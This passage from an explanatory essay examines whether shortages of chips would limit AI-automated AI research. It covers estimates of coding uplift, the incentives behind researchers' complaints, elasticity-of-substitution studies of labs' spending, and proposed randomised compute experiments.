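Kwa's note on Anthropic's code offers a check that doesn't depend on how productive people feel. He calculates a 2.8-fold uplift by taking the square root of the eightfold rise in merged code, because he assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time.

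That formula assumes that coding and a researcher's other work are neither strong complements nor strong substitutes. Kwa shows that the answer hardly changes if they are either. The table gives some of his results, which all assume eight times as much code.

| Elasticity of substitution between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
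| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding and other work, such as thinking and meetings, are complements, researchers who code faster move time to the other work, so they could have produced eight times as much code only by coding extremely fast. In the extreme case, where nothing could make up for a shortage of other work, even instant coding would only double the amount of code. If the two are substitutes, researchers who code faster spend most of the week coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. Eight times as much code therefore counts against the idea that coding was already so fast that speeding it up was useless, provided the extra code is worth having.

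Much of the increase in Anthropic's code may come from wordier or nearly worthless code. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's more cautious model gives an uplift of between 1.8 and 2.1. His colleague Nate Rush suggests that the code could be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it nearly worthless, leaving roughly 2.5 times as much real code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa's own estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

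Even this check relies on opinion, because Kwa took the 50% share of coding time from the median of the values people told him seemed reasonable. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%. Owen's interviewees in 2024 also said that coding and debugging took up much of their time, but nobody had timed them.

Still, the uplift of 1.6 to 2.8 times estimated from the code is fairly close to the 1.4 to 2 times that METR's respondents reported for value, and well below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's own survey. Staff seem right that AI helps them a great deal, but they also seem to overstate how much.

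The amount of code doesn't show what limits the researchers now. A reader of the forum copy of Kwa's note described a team that can test more product ideas, and faster, but finds good ones about as often as before. By the earlier definitions, that team is limited by ideas even if it merges much more code.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Honest mistakes in different directions would partly cancel out, but motives can push many answers the same way. A founder raising money has good reason to say the lab lacks chips, because money can buy chips more reliably than it can buy ideas. Team leads competing for free chips and former Google researchers recruiting for their start-ups also gain from complaining about a chip shortage.

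Labs have more mixed reasons for reporting a large or small uplift. Anthropic sells coding agents, so large gains among its own engineers are good advertising. But its safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, which gives it a reason to report less. It isn't obvious which motive is stronger, and the company's statements may be honest either way.

Answers deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interest, as with Shazeer's "plenty of compute" and Liang's remark to investors that money would not speed up data labelling. Neither proves that compute was plentiful in general, but both are more credible than a lab's claim that it needs more compute when it is asking investors to pay for it.

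The details needed to check these complaints are confidential. Researchers can usually say in public that they need more compute, but not how many chips an experiment takes or how long it waits to run. Outside evaluators work under similar limits. For its review of the February risk report, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing that time, but in the autumn it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

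The researchers who give these accounts are also not a random sample. Forethought found its five interviewees through its authors' networks, and podcasts invite researchers who are already well known. Former Google staff can criticise how the company allocates chips more freely than current staff. Researchers who had enough chips to do what they wanted had less reason to leave, and reporters had less reason to call them. Even if each report is accurate, it is therefore hard to tell how common compute shortages are among researchers from how often the press reports them.

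### What a true complaint about chips proves

Even if a researcher is right that good experiments are waiting for chips, more labour, human or artificial, might still do more than lengthen the queue.

But researchers can be short of chips and still believe that better colleagues would greatly speed up their lab's progress. A lab that spends its money well would like more of everything it buys, and labs also compete fiercely for people, as the price Google paid to bring back Shazeer shows. Forethought reports that the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its top employee instead of its median one.

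Epoch AI once illustrated the argument with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which another study had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought calculates that at that elasticity, if labour and compute have equal weight today, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve more than about six times as fast with present chips.

Forethought doubts that the figure applies to AI research. The factory studies mostly looked at effects within a year or so, when the ratio of workers to machines had changed by perhaps a factor of two, whereas automated research might multiply labour by thousands. They also counted only additional workers, not workers who think faster or better. AI researchers can also test ideas on smaller models, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

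A thought experiment challenges the argument more directly. Imagine a lab with today's chips whose staff all think ten times as slowly. By the factory model, it would make progress about four times as slowly as a real lab. Suppose the slow lab's economists apply the same model to themselves. Their researchers also ask for chips and their managers also want better staff, so the economists assume that labour and compute have equal weight and conclude that unlimited labour could make the lab at most six times as fast. That estimate would be far too low, because thinking at our speed would make them four times as fast, and by the model the true limit is more than twenty times their pace.

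The economists wrongly assume that their own position is the balanced one. Anyone who puts the limit at six times today's pace has to explain why today's labs are balanced when the slow lab wasn't. Researchers' complaints that they are short of chips can't explain the difference if the slow lab's staff would complain too, and they probably would. Although short of time to write experiments, they could use their spare chips to run each test at full size instead of on a small model, or to have computers try thousands of variations of a design automatically. They would soon be asking for more chips as well.

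In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 staff and a year to use it. SlowCorp has 800 staff, none of them better than the median researcher at a frontier lab, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 staff, all as good as the best, and 50 years. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. By the same logic, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is twenty times.

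They acknowledge that the two steps may not be alike. Adding staff brings diminishing returns, which is why they made the workforce fifty times larger on the way up but only five times smaller on the way down. A week is also an awkward length of time for people, who take days just to get started. Their best counterexample is a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of the water but wouldn't gain much from a hundred times as much. If labs have already adjusted their staff and chips to each other, a large increase in either might similarly help much less than an equally large cut would hurt.

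Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that any one input to AI research would stop mattering because the others were scarce. The compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, with no obvious point at which this happened. A sceptic can reply that the number of near-full-size experiments hasn't grown nearly as much. METR's November finding that progress has roughly doubled is some evidence from a real lab, but it covers an uplift of perhaps 4 to 12 times, and the debate is mostly about much larger ones.

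The thought experiment doesn't prove that more labour will keep helping. The figures of ten and twenty are guesses, made by people who expect AI to speed up research a great deal. But it does show that researchers' current complaints aren't enough to establish a future limit. Defending a low limit would require evidence about the experiments themselves, for example that labs already choose them almost as well as anyone could.

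### What labs' spending suggests

Labs' spending decisions provide evidence that doesn't depend on what anyone says. If chips become cheaper relative to staff, a lab that can easily replace one with the other should buy many more chips per employee, while a lab that can't should change the ratio little. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale use this idea to study OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimate the elasticity of substitution by comparing research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing.

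Their first estimate is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Taken literally, this means that if compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a lab uses about six times as much of it per employee and triples its spending on chips relative to staff.

Their other estimate, which treats experiments close in size to the lab's biggest models as the scarce input, is −0.10. The true elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make the two inputs perfect complements, so extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

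The two estimates differ because they measure the price of compute differently. A given amount of computing became much cheaper, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace staff. But the biggest models grew so fast that each near-full-size experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages. Labs still spent a growing share on those experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

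Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways:

| Data used | Elasticity if the input is compute | Elasticity if the input is near-full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four labs, 2014–2024 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the pattern as qualitatively the same throughout. However, with different compute prices the first estimate falls to 0.89, just below one, which indicates complements, so even the finding of substitutes depends on the compute prices used.

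The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-full-size experiments a lab could run never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

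Spending data can't yet settle how far small experiments can replace large ones, and Forethought's interviewees disagreed about it. Better spending figures would help, but someone would still have to find out how often results from small models hold for large ones.

### Drawing lots for chips

Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI later argued, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that existing data can't do much more to advance the debate. The experiments they propose include giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the algorithms. Another would test how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones.

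In METR's trials, developers who had got used to AI refused to work without it, so a lab running such an experiment should hand out extra chips at random and not take any away. It could give some teams twice the chips, some twice the computing power for their coding agents, some both, and the rest neither. Managers who didn't know which team had received what could then judge the results. The lab would learn whether chips or coding helped more, and whether the two together helped more than their separate gains would suggest.

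The experiment would have to be large. Even with 246 tasks, METR's first trial could only narrow AI's effect on developers to a slowdown of between 2% and 39%. Research projects are fewer and vary much more in value, so a lab with 40 teams could probably detect only large effects within a few months.

A cheaper version would fit into what labs already do. OpenAI's research chiefs rank about 300 projects every month or two, and some fall near the cutoff for getting more compute. OpenAI could give extra compute to some of those borderline projects at random and compare the results a few months later. That would measure how much additional chips would improve results, which a researcher's complaint can't do. Ho and Whitfill point out that only a few organisations have enough chips to run such tests at the scale of the biggest models. These are the frontier labs, which would have the same commercial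 reasons to keep the results secret that Anthropic gave for its redactions.
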